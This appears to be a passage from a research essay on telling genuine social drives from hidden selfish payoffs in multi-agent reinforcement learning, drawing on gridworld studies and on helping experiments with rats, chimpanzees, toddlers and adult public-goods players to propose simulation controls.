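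*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people with learning agents in the river-cleaning game Clean Up. The 120 people and 120 agents played in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, people saw only their own cleaning record, and agents received a very noisy version of everyone's. Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable, and both took turns cleaning the river.

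This looks like a demonstration that reputation pays, but the agents also had a built-in reputation motive. If x is an agent's recent cleaning and x̄ is the group's average, the researchers added

−α · max(x̄ − x, 0) − β · max(x − x̄, 0)

to its reward, with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. Falling one unit behind the average therefore cost an agent about 2.7 points, and getting one unit ahead cost about 0.18. The noise in the anonymous condition corrupted the information this motive worked on. The experiment had no identifiable agents without the motive, so it cannot show what a good reputation would have been worth to a selfish agent.

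Clean Up may contain another payoff. Players could fine each other, and a fine took 50 points from the recipient. If being identifiable made shirkers easier to single out, agents could have avoided fines by cleaning. Hughes and colleagues did not vary the fines, because they wanted to study a reputation mechanism that works without punishment.

### Randomised shared interests

An agent can also learn to return favours in training and keep doing so when it receives none of its partner's reward. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained such agents by randomly grouping them in every episode and randomly setting how much of each other's reward the group members received. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these shares, with its own level of noise. Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each received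 only its own points and knew it.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2, agents trained in this way cooperated with each other. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker's explanation is that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend must judge by the partner's behavior. Uncertainty was important, since agents that shared rewards equally within their groups and knew exactly who belonged to each group never learned to reciprocate.

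Some of the agents also learned about partners by watching. Baker had three agents take turns to play in pairs, then replaced one with a fixed policy and kept another out of the game until the last round. The agent kept out usually cooperated with the fixed policy if it had cooperated with others, and defected if it had not. Selfish agents never learned to do this. In a harder test, agents could only imperfectly tell a partner they already knew from one that always defected.

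In the final game, the agents treat kind agents kindly and are guarded with the rest, even though each agent is by then rewarded only for its own payoff. They are also a poor substitute for a selfish baseline, because they were trained with a share in each other's rewards.

### A partner who is useful alive

On the board with predators, feeding a partner can benefit the agent because a living partner keeps protecting it. If the partner saves the agent an average of 0.05 points of damage per step, its survival is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5 points, at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore gains by giving up 1 point for a meal that keeps the partner alive. But if a third agent could drive off the predators just as well, losing one of the two protectors might do the agent no harm. A selfish agent might therefore look devoted to its partner when the two are alone, but indifferent to it when the third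 agent is present.

A partner can be useful just by being present. If predators attack whichever agent is closest, a second agent halves the first one's risk, so the first benefits from feeding it to keep it alive as a decoy. A designer could miss this payoff even after checking that the partner never fights or gives food back.

In Baker's Oasis world, rewards can lead two agents to side with each other against a third. Each of the three agents receives +1 for every step it stays alive and a large penalty for dying. Agents lose health over time, regain it by eating, and can attack each other. There is only enough food for two. An agent that dies returns at the edge of the area after 100 steps, so to keep the food, the other two have to cooperate against it repeatedly, even when one of them is injured and would be easy to kill.

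Agents trained with randomised interests formed alliances of this kind, and in some runs a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths. Someone who watched only the two allies would see one spare its wounded companion, but would miss that it was also helping to keep the third agent away from the food. Selfish agents formed no alliances, died more often and collected less reward, even though an alliance would have benefited them. When Baker fixed the teams at two against one, the pair controlled the food and did better than any alliance the agents had formed themselves.

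Sometimes agents have to help each other to keep their shared world in good condition. Geng and colleagues studied a game with a productive state, where help is worth b_A to the recipient, and a degraded state, where it is worth only b_B. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c in either state. If either agent withholds help, the next round takes place in the degraded state, and the world recovers once both help again. An agent that withholds help once saves c now but loses b_A − b_B a round later, so a selfish agent does better by helping when γ(b_A − b_B) > c. If b_A = 3, b_B = 1 and c = 1, γ has to exceed one half.

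The selfish agents in this game learned to help in both states, with no information about how their partner had behaved. Their help is harder to recognise as self-interest than an exchange of favours, because they don't retaliate and seem to help unconditionally.

### Episodes that end when the partner dies

A simulation runs in episodes, and the program resets the world after each one. A designer may end an episode as soon as any agent dies, perhaps only because that is simpler than continuing without it. This rule gives each agent a large stake in the others' survival.

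Suppose an agent earns +1 for every step it survives and has a γ of 0.99. If the episode could go on indefinitely, its future reward is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If its partner is going to starve in ten steps, the agent will collect the first ten rewards, worth 9.6 in total, and lose all later ones, worth 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90. A meal that lowers the risk of this death by only two percentage points is therefore worth 1.8.

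Help is worth less if it only delays the end of the episode. Keeping the partner alive for another 20 steps is worth about 16 points. If the episode would stop after 150 steps anyway, preventing the death preserves about 68 points. All of these amounts are much larger than the 1 point the agent loses for a meal.

If the partner also earns +1 per step, it gains the same 90 points from surviving. The helper's gain then equals b, so w is 1, as it is with a full team reward. A social drive with λ = 0.2 would add 18 points to the value of helping, but a selfish agent would already help without it. A reader could not tell this from the list of rewards, because the helper's gain comes from the rule for ending the episode.

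The selfish agent needs its partner alive but not comfortable, so it might ignore moderate hunger and hurry over with food when the partner is close to death. To an observer, this can look like a response to distress. A drive that penalizes the agent for every step its partner is hungry would usually make it help earlier.

The effect reverses if the agents lose a point at every step, a common way to make them hurry. Ending the episode early then saves points, so a partner's death in ten steps saves the survivor about 90. A selfish agent may leave its partner to starve or even attack it, and a modest social drive might be too weak to prevent this. The same ending rule can thus make a selfish agent look caring or hide a social drive that works, depending on the sign of the reward. Oasis doesn't have this problem because the other agents keep playing when one dies.

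### Selection among relatives and groups

Some simulations let agents reproduce, so that policies or reward functions can spread because of how many copies they leave. A tendency to help can then succeed even if no helper ever gets anything back. Hamilton's rule, from the biologist William Hamilton's work in 1964, gives the condition:

hb > c.

Biologists usually write r for relatedness, but we use h to avoid confusion with reward. For full siblings h is one half, so giving up 1 to provide a sibling with a meal worth 3 passes the test. For first cousins h is one eighth, so providing the same meal fails.

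Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) turned the rule into a reward function in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and h is the fraction of positions at which two agents' strings match. For example, the strings 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 match at three of four positions, so h is three quarters. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the payoff of the agent it is playing.

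In the main experiment, 64 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Each agent had six genes, and each possible combination of genes appeared once. The agents knew which opponent they faced but not its genes, remembered nothing of its past behaviour, and had a γ of 0. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose h exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. With b = 3 and c = 1, they cooperated with opponents that shared at least three of their six genes. Without the gene-based reward, all the agents defected.

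Agents can also benefit their relatives without being able to tell them apart from non-relatives. Rosseau and colleagues placed agents in eight communities of eight, whose members shared the same genes, and gave each agent a single policy for all its neighbours. Cooperation was more common when most links stayed inside the communities. In a world where offspring appear next to their parents, a habit of feeding whoever is nearby will mostly benefit kin, but an observer would see agents that are generous to all their neighbours. Some cooperation also appeared in the selfish baseline, which had no gene-based reward.

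The gene-based reward is a social drive, with h in place of λ. It rewards an agent immediately for benefits to its genes that natural selection would produce over generations. In a population that actually reproduces, relatedness adds nothing to an agent's environment payoff during its life. A selfish learner in that world would have no reason to help its relatives, even though selection favoured agents that did.

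Rosseau and colleagues also propose a reward for more open-ended worlds. An agent earns +1 for each step that at least one copy of its genes is alive, plus h for every other gene string still present. At γ = 0.99, saving a half-related agent that would otherwise die in ten steps would be worth about 45 points if it were the last carrier of its genes, and nothing if another copy existed.

Choosing whole groups to reproduce can have a similar effect. If an experimenter copies every member of the team with the highest total score, the helper's loss (c) and its partner's gain (b) both count toward that total, so helping improves the team's chances whenever b > c. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which altruistic motives evolved when group members' fitness was linked, but not when it depended on individual rewards.

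### Payoffs that selfish agents fail to find

Selfish agents often fail to help even when helping would earn them more. The selfish agents in Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma ended up defecting against each other in every round. Yet c/b was one half and γ was 0.9, so by Geng and colleagues' condition each would have earned more by cooperating with a partner that punished defection. In another of Baker's games, five agents each chose a companion. Two agents that chose each other earned 2 points each, and an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2. Selfish agents formed no pairs and averaged 0.

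In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards designed a gridworld around this kind of failure. They call it the Manitokan task, after the practice among Plains Indigenous nations in North America of leaving goods at effigies for later travellers. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door. If both doors are open, each agent earns another 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 150 steps.

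The agent that opens its door first can keep the key or drop it for the other. It has no further use for the key, and the reward for opening both doors is twice what it earned for opening its own. Even if its partner took 30 steps to find and use the key, dropping it would be worth about 0.74 points at γ = 0.99. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether its partner has already used it, which is why Malenfant and Richards call a dropped key a hidden gift.

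The experiments covered nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for teams, with ten runs of each. Under all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Under most of the team algorithms, the agents almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Some of the other agents still opened their own doors regularly, so they had learned to use the key but not to pass it on. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

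Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped the simplest algorithm, a plain policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. All the agents had a form of memory, so with this record they could remember until the reward arrived that they had dropped the key. The other algorithms still failed with the same information. Even the successful one gave very uneven results, which became steadier when Malenfant and Richards added a correction to account for the partner also learning.

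If a researcher had used any of the nine original agents as a selfish baseline, its behaviour would have suggested that passing on the key brought no payoff. A social drive that got the agents to drop the key might only have led them to a payoff that was already there, as with the green mushrooms. Hughes and colleagues think their reputation motive worked in a similar way, mainly by leading the group to discover that cleaning the river was worthwhile. By the end of training, the motive contributed little to the agents' reward compared with the apples.

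In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) observed a related failure with four agents in a world divided into quarters, each with its own kind of berry. Rewards rose steeply with the number of different kinds an agent held at the end of an episode, so all four could have gained by trading. Over 7,000 episodes, the agents learned to hoard and almost stopped putting berries down. This is weaker evidence of a missed payoff than the Manitokan task provides, because an agent that gives away a berry gains only if others leave something for it in return.

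Settings unrelated to payoffs can also determine what a baseline learns. Geng and colleagues trained agents in a game where both helping and not helping were stable, and changed only how many interactions each agent averaged over before updating its estimates. Agents that averaged over fewer interactions escaped mutual defection sooner, because chance had more influence on each update. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, larger neural networks led to more cooperation in Wolfpack, where joint hunting is the harder skill, and to more aggression in Gathering, where aiming the beam is the harder skill.

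A baseline agent can also help when helping is against its own interest. In a single round with no future consequences, a selfish agent always does better by withholding help. But Geng and colleagues found that agents that began with optimistic estimates could keep helping if they tried random actions too rarely to correct those estimates. With b = 3 and c = 1, this could happen when they acted at random less than about 42 per cent of the time.

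Even if a selfish baseline agent does not help, helping may still increase its payoff, so the designer has to calculate the payoff as well. In a small world, the designer can do this directly from the rules. Geng and colleagues fix a policy for every agent, calculate the expected return of each available action, and check whether the helpful one is best. The calculation should include only the agent's own environment payoff, not any social drive.

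In larger worlds, payoffs have to be measured. Leibo and colleagues took policies that had learned to cooperate and policies that had learned to defect, played them against each other in every combination, and averaged the scores into a table of four payoffs. This works only if the cooperative policies are competent, since incompetent ones would make helping look less rewarding than it is. Hughes and colleagues instead used scores from ordinary play to check whether players who clean more than the rest of their group score lower, while groups that clean more score higher. This is easier, but a skilled player might both clean more and collect more apples, which would hide some of the reward that players give up by cleaning.

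Whether helping raises a selfish agent's score can depend on its partner. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by defecting against one. With a defector, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating lowers its score by one point in either case. In a Stag Hunt, it earns 4 by cooperating with a cooperator and 3 by defecting, and the payoffs with a defector are the same. Two selfish agents that learn the Stag Hunt together may both settle on defecting, since neither can improve its score alone. A designer who measured the payoff only with these two agents would conclude that helping lowers an agent's score by one point, even though it raises the score by one point when the partner already helps.

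## Controls developed in experiments with animals, children and adults

To learn why one rat frees another, experimenters have removed possible rewards one at a time to see whether the helping continues. They change the situation because they cannot raise a rat without the suspected motive or read the payoffs from a program. Many of these changes would also work in a gridworld.

### Separating food from contact

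In the 1950s many psychologists thought that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. This can't be checked in ordinary life, because the same mother provides both milk and contact. In 1958 the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated the two by giving infant rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one with a soft cloth cover. Half the infants got milk from the wire mother and half from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time on the cloth mother.

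Food therefore could not explain the infants' attachment to the cloth mother. The cloth mother had no feelings or needs, so the infants were not responding to anyone's state either. Harlow had found a different reward, the feel of something soft. The drive to seek it is innate, but it is not a social drive in the sense used here.

In a simulation, the designer can put food and the partner in different parts of the board. If an agent still stays close to a partner that never feeds or protects it, food and protection from the partner are not the reason.

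### Rats that open a door

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, locked a rat in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena while its cagemate roamed free, once a day for 12 days. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a door, which took some force, but nobody had taught it to do this. By the last days, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes.

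Another 40 rats had a tube with no live rat inside. The tube held a toy rat for 8 of them and was empty for the other 32, of which 12 also had a cagemate moving freely behind a perforated screen. Only 5 of the 40 became regular openers. The group with the screen is the most informative, because those rats had a live companion and a door to open, but no trapped rat to free. In another test, a second tube held five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes equally fast, and in about half the trials the freed rat ate some of the chocolate.

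A rat that opens the door also gains a companion, so it may be opening the door for company. To remove that reward, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues let the trapped rat out into a separate compartment. Nine free rats spent about four weeks with a cagemate in the tube and about four weeks with the tube empty, with the order varied between rats. They kept opening the door for a cagemate and gradually stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

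But all nine had first spent 12 days on the original task, where opening the door did bring company, so they might have learned a habit of opening it whenever they saw a trapped rat. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) reports that two other research groups repeated the test with rats that had no such history, and those rats did not keep opening the door. In one of these experiments, published in 2014, experienced rats kept touching the door even when this no longer freed anyone, and trapped rats often went back into the tube. The experimenters concluded that the free and trapped rats were both looking for company, and that a trapped rat leaves at first only because the tube is unfamiliar. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* also reports that, after a series of trials with a trapped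 rat in a box, rats kept opening the box when it was empty.

Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, where they kept the rats apart from the first session. A clear divider with small holes separated the pair after release, and opening the door put more distance between them. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, while none of eight opened an empty tube. In a second group, 31 of 56 became regular openers. This is strong evidence that company after release is not necessary for helping. It may still contribute, since about half of these rats helped, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the original task, although the figures come from different laboratories.

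Ruzal and colleagues also tried to make company less rewarding. They used a drug to suppress the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, in eight rats learning the original task. This resembles an ablation in a simulated agent. Five of the eight still learned to free the trapped rat, but with the drug they interacted with it less afterwards. However, the rats received the drug only on alternate days in the first week, so they could have learned to open the door on the days between.

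### The tube and the water

Even without a companion inside, a tube may attract a burrowing animal because it resembles a tunnel. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, mice that had opened one of two occupied tubes tended to stay inside it for a long time. They were slow to open the second, and some never did. A mouse that mainly wanted to free its companions would have had no reason to stop after the first.

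Nugroho and colleagues doubt that the tube distresses the rat inside. They locked rats in a tube for most of a 20-minute session on each of four days. On the fifth day the tube stayed open, and the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. If entrapment doesn't bother a rat, its cagemate has no distress to respond to. But an animal may like a shelter that it can leave and still dislike being shut in it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded alarm calls in 15 per cent of sound samples when a rat was trapped, compared with 3 to 5 per cent when none was. Nugroho and colleagues consider such calls an unreliable sign of distress.

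Other laboratories used a pool instead of the tube. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* describes an experiment in which rats opened a door for a soaked companion but not for one in the same pool without water. The dry pool removed both the companion's discomfort and the water, and Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that the water itself mattered. Their rats preferred releasing a wet rat to releasing a dry one, and through five further experiments the researchers traced this preference to company and to the appeal of being near a pool.

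In 2020 Cox and Reichel reported that rats would release a companion from water even when they could not interact with it afterwards. *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior* describes a later experiment of this kind, in which a helper on a dry platform pulls a chain that lets a rat standing in 10 centimetres of water escape to a separate dry compartment. This setup prevents the rats from interacting after the release but leaves the pool in place, so it addresses only one of Schwartz and colleagues' two explanations.

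How strongly rats want to free each other also varies between experiments. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open the door before the test began. The rats then opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but less readily than for food. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation* raised the work needed to open the door from session to session until the rats gave up. They worked harder for sugar than to free a partner. This procedure is the same as raising c in a simulation and has the same limitation, which is that the stopping point measures the total value of the act to the rat, including any company or interest in the door.

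The two sides have not fully engaged with each other's results. In *An opinion on the interpretation of social release in rats*, Blystad (2021) calls the trapped-rat model controversial. According to Nugroho and colleagues, Blystad suspects that empathy researchers tend not to cite studies that count against their view.

In a simulation, the matching control releases the partner into an area that the helper can never enter, from the first training episode onward. It also includes runs on the same board with an empty trap. The agent's tendency to open the empty trap shows how much the trap itself attracts it.

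### The comparison with ants

Rats trying to free a trapped companion dig at the tube holding it and bite the tube. Some ants similarly pull at the legs of a trapped nestmate and bite whatever holds it. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue among ants, calls the similarity striking. In Oxford University's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'*, a team led by the zoologist Alex Kacelnik points out that researchers attributed the rats' behaviour, but not the ants', to empathy.

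The team argues that the rescue alone cannot show empathy in rats, not that rats lack it. Natural selection can favour rescue in any species whose members tend to live among relatives or depend on each other's survival. This selection is the ultimate cause of rescue, but the immediate mechanism could be anything from concern for a companion to a fixed response to a chemical. The ant's counterpart in a simulation is an agent with a handwritten rule to open any occupied trap. If this agent passes a test for a social drive, the test measures only whether an agent opens traps.

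### Chimpanzees and an action with opposite effects

In most experiments on helping, an animal can either act or do nothing, and acting helps. An animal that simply likes handling the apparatus will therefore seem kind. In 2011, researchers at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda controlled for this by building two versions of an apparatus in which the same action had opposite effects.

One chimpanzee, the recipient, could shake peanuts out of a box when it was unlocked. Another, the actor, sat across a corridor and could pull out a peg connected to the box. Pulling the peg unlocked the box for six actors and locked it for seven others. The actors could not get any peanuts.

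At first, actors with the helpful version pulled the peg in 83 per cent of trials, and those with the harmful version pulled it in 86 per cent. Both rates fell over the 16 trials, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers attribute the early pulling to stimulus enhancement, an attraction to objects that another animal is acting on. Without the harmful version for comparison, the 83 per cent rate would have counted as strong evidence of kindness, and the same animals had appeared helpful in earlier studies that had no such comparison.

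A test at the end showed that the actors had not understood the peg, so their indifference to its effects did not show indifference to the recipient. The researchers therefore let them learn how it worked by getting the food themselves. When they could reach the box, actors with the helpful version then pulled the peg 96 per cent of the time, and those with the harmful version never did. With a recipient at the box, both groups seldom pulled it, and no more often than when the other chimpanzee sat in a third room, where the peg did not affect it.

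This second result is better evidence that the chimpanzees did not care about the outcome, although it comes from only 11 actors. The training may also have taught them that the peg was worth pulling only for their own food. The researchers acknowledge that peanuts may have been too small a stake, and that chimpanzees might help a companion escape confinement.

In a simulation, the designer can likewise train two groups of agents on boards that look the same. On one board, a lever feeds the partner, and on the other, it takes away the partner's food. If both groups pull the lever equally often after having time to learn what it does, they are not pulling it for the partner's sake.

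### A partner that has no needs

Another control, suggested by stimulus enhancement, is a decoy with a partner's shape and colour that replays movements recorded from the partner in another episode. The decoy never gets hungry, and giving it food has no effect. If an agent delivers as much food to the decoy as to a real partner, the agent's behaviour depends on how the partner looks and moves.

Such a result would not prove that the agent has no social drive. A drive that relies on crude signs of another agent's presence, as Byrnes thinks human drives do, might also respond to a good decoy. The agent must also be able to perceive the difference, because if hunger is invisible on the board, an agent with a social drive may feed both.

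A less drastic control keeps the partner and changes only its state. *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners* reports an experiment that varied how distressed a trapped owner appeared. A dog that just wants to reach its owner should open the door whether or not the owner seems distressed. In a gridworld, the designer can hold the partner's hunger at zero in some episodes and let it rise in others.

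A partner without needs can show whether an agent responds to need or to movement, but not whether a response to need comes from a social drive or a payoff. On the board with predators, a partner that cannot starve will keep guarding the agent even when unfed, so a selfish agent will stop feeding it, just as an agent with a social drive would. To tell these two agents apart, the designer also has to remove the predators.

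### Toddlers who get a reward

Children start helping adults at around their first birthday. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), they do so whether or not anyone is watching, encouraging or thanking them. But they might help because someone rewarded them for it in the past. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, addressed this possibility by adding a reward and then taking it away.

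An adult at a desk dropped an object, such as a pen, and tried to pick it up but could not reach it. Each of the 36 children first helped five times. Each time, twelve of them received a cube that they could use to work a jingling toy, twelve received thanks and praise, and twelve received no response. In the second phase, no child received anything, and the children had to leave an attractive musical toy to help. The children who had received no response in the first phase helped in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for those who had been praised and 53 per cent for those who had received cubes.

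Warneken and Tomasello conclude that the children helped for its own sake until the cubes gave them a different reason, a change psychologists call overjustification. The 89 per cent is the more direct evidence against a material payoff, because those children kept helping without ever getting a cube. The fall to 53 per cent is harder to interpret. A child who helped only for cubes would also stop when the cubes ran out, and disappointment might have put off a child who still wanted to help.

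A simple reinforcement learner would behave differently from the children, who helped less after receiving cubes than children who had never received one. Suppose helping is worth λb − c to the agent, plus the value of a cube while cubes are available. When the cubes stop, the agent's estimate of this value is too high and falls back towards λb − c, so the agent should help at least as often as one that never received a cube. To reproduce the children's behaviour, designers would have to add something else, such as a drive that weakens when outside rewards accompany it.

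Later studies had mixed results. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) found a similar effect on sharing in three-year-olds. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward, and suggests that rewards undermine helping only when they come as a surprise afterwards. But the reward was not a surprise in Warneken and Tomasello's procedure, because the adult held out the cube while reaching for the object. A simpler explanation is that the older children, unlike the toddlers, could still earn their reward when the researchers measured their helping.

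In the undergraduate thesis *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the experiment in Medellín with 51 four-year-olds, using toy banknotes as the reward. All 18 children in the reward group helped in every trial of the second phase, as did 28 of the 30 children who reached that phase in the other groups. When nearly everyone helps every time, an experiment has little chance of detecting a weaker motive. The same problem arises in a simulation if helping lowers an agent's payoff so little that every agent helps.

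Researchers have also measured children's pupils, which widen with arousal. In one experiment, two-year-olds' pupils widened when an adult could not reach an object and narrowed once the adult had it, whether the child or a bystander had handed it over. So the children seemed to want the adult to get the object and not to care who helped. *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* cautions that several of the key pupil results have not been directly replicated, and that children may help because they enjoy doing things with adults.

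A simulation can copy both controls. The designer can give one group of agents a payoff for helping, remove it, and then compare them with a group that never received one. In some episodes, a third agent can feed the partner, to show whether the first agent values the partner being fed or only doing the feeding itself.

### Adults who play with computers

Economists often use the public goods game to study cooperation among adults. In the version that *The determinants of trust* describes, four players each receive 10 units of money and choose how much to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 16 units. But players get back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute, so a selfish player should contribute nothing.

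A contributor loses c = 0.6 on each unit, and the other three players gain b = 1.2 between them. Someone who cares about the others' total gain should therefore contribute only if λ is above one half.

In public goods games, people often contribute a good deal at first and less in later rounds. A common explanation is that they are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop if others contribute too little. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (Battu and Srinivasan, 2020) starts from this explanation. *The determinants of trust* measured conditional cooperation by asking people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. It rated people as more reciprocal the more steeply their stated contributions rose with that average.

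Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues have argued that many players don't understand at first that contributing loses them money. In 2013 they compared the usual game with a "black box" version, in which players put money in and got money back without knowing that other people were involved. In 2016 they told people that the other players were computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution. People divided into the same types as when playing with humans, and many matched the computers' contributions. Since b is zero in such a game, concern for others' earnings could not justify contributing.

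Both explanations predict that contributions will fall, one because players are disappointed in each other and the other because they learn how to earn more. Most experiments cannot distinguish between them because they show players both their own earnings and the others' choices after every round. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed the two kinds of information separately in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. Contributions declined more when players saw their own earnings than when they saw the others' choices. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* also found that people learned to contribute less when they played with computers that chose at random, and so had no other people to be disappointed in.

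Researchers who defend social preferences have used the same control in reply. In 2024 Wang and colleagues gave players more training and found that they contributed more to humans than to computers, and divided into different types with each. They suggest that contributions to computers may come from social norms. If so, subtracting those contributions as confusion would underestimate social motives. The result also fits the evidence that players learn, since someone can be confused at first and still care about other people once the rules are clear.

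An equivalent control in a simulation offers the payoff without a partner. On the board with predators, the designer can add a slot that drives predators away whenever the agent puts in a meal, just as a fed partner would. With b = 3, w = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the agent should stop filling the slot when giving up a meal loses it more than 1.5 points, but continue to feed its partner up to a loss of 2.1. The difference of 0.6 is again λb. Because both thresholds come from a single agent, the designer does not have to assume that a separately trained selfish baseline learned equally well.

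### Helping that ends an unpleasant signal

None of these controls shows exactly what the helper finds rewarding about the other's relief. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats open the door to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". In University of Chicago Magazine, Ben-Ami Bartal describes the free rat as catching its companion's distress and getting a reward when the distress ends.

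Drug experiments support the idea that the helper's feelings matter. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given the anti-anxiety drug midazolam did not open a tube to free a trapped cagemate. They still opened one for chocolate, so they were able to do the task. Nadolol, which reduces bodily arousal, did not affect helping, according to the University of Chicago's *Study finds anti-anxiety drug limits rats' empathetic behavior*. Rats may need to feel uneasy to help, though midazolam could also have made them less attentive to the trapped rat.

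Kacelnik's team considers it potentially selfish to help another animal in order to stop its stress signals, and does not count this as empathy. *Animal empathy reconsidered* takes a more graded view, in which animals can have some components of empathy without others. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Empathetic Rats Are* (2026) summarises its conclusion as empathy "to a certain extent". For someone testing a social drive, the disagreement is partly about terminology. A built-in reward for the end of a partner's cries depends on another agent's state, and the environment adds no reward of its own, so it is a social drive whether or not it counts as empathy.

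But it matters a lot in practice when the helper can stop the signal in another way. Nugroho and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rat was trapped in a cylinder so small that it visibly struggled. The free rats avoided the cylinder instead of pressing the lever to release the trapped rat. Nugroho and colleagues take this as evidence against empathy. We would also expect this behavior from an animal that finds the sight of distress unpleasant and has room to move away, just as Byrnes's learner shuts its eyes to the spider.

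Kacelnik's team proposes the reverse test, a situation in which moving away would reduce the trapped animal's distress. A simulation can offer a simpler choice between bringing food to a hungry partner and using a switch that silences its cries but leaves it hungry. An agent whose reward depends on the cries will use the switch if that takes less effort than bringing food. An agent whose reward depends on the partner's hunger will bring food if the drive is strong enough to outweigh the effort. But the designer may not be able to predict the choice from the reward function alone. If the drive works through a learned estimate of the partner's condition, and crying was the best sign of hunger in training, the agent may treat a silent partner as a fed one.

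## Making help costly or unrewarded in a simulation

A simulation's designer can remove the payoffs for helping by changing the program. But each removal makes the simulated world less realistic, and some can hide a social drive that would affect behavior in other environments.

### Removing the ways to be repaid

An agent can't earn a return favour from a partner it will never meet again. The surest way to arrange this is to pair each agent with a new partner for a single encounter and clear its memory afterwards. In a lasting population, random pairing has the same effect only if the population is large enough. Suppose that an agent refuses to help a partner, which then refuses to help it whenever they meet again. Among N agents, the two meet with probability 1/(N − 1) in each round, so the refusal saves c now but loses

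γ(b − c) / [(1 − γ)(N − 1)]

in future gains. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing is the better choice from 20 agents upwards at γ = 0.9, but only from 200 upwards at γ = 0.99. The population would have to be larger still if agents that witnessed the refusal also stopped helping.

Pairing an agent with a stranger is a poor test of instincts that depend on familiarity, such as friendship, because an agent that cares only about partners it knows would fail even though its drive works. The designer could instead let two agents live side by side for a while where neither can help the other, then give one of them a single chance to help before separating them for good.

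The designer can remove the benefits of a good reputation by hiding who helped. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) does this in a game of Tag, where three helpers protect a leader from its pursuers. The helpers can see everyone but are themselves invisible. In other worlds, giving all agents the same colour may not be enough, because others could still recognise a helper by its position or habits.

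Anonymity also removes the cause of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, the pleasure of believing that others think well of you. An agent with only this drive would have no reason to help in secret. To test for this drive, the designer could let other agents see who helped but give them no way to reward or punish anyone.

The designer can also make the recipient unable to repay help, for example by giving it no actions. The recipient could still benefit the helper as a decoy for predators. The designer can check for such benefits by running an agent that never helps, with the recipient fed, unfed and absent, and comparing the agent's own scores. If all three are equal, the recipient's presence and condition make no difference to that agent's payoff. A helpless recipient is realistic for some kinds of care, such as feeding an infant, but it can't ask for help or show gratitude, and some social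 drives may need such signals.

A less drastic method is to train the recipient beforehand and then stop its learning, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did with their leader. A recipient with a fixed policy can still move and react, but cannot learn to reward its helper. Its fixed behavior could still benefit the helper by accident, so the designer should compare the scores here too.

If one agent's death ends the episode for both, a selfish agent may benefit greatly from keeping its partner alive. The designer can avoid this by removing the dead agent and letting the other continue until a fixed time. But if an agent has a drive that subtracts points at every step while its partner is hungry, and the deductions stop when the partner dies, the agent gains by letting a hungry partner die quickly. The program should therefore continue the deductions as if the dead partner were still starving.

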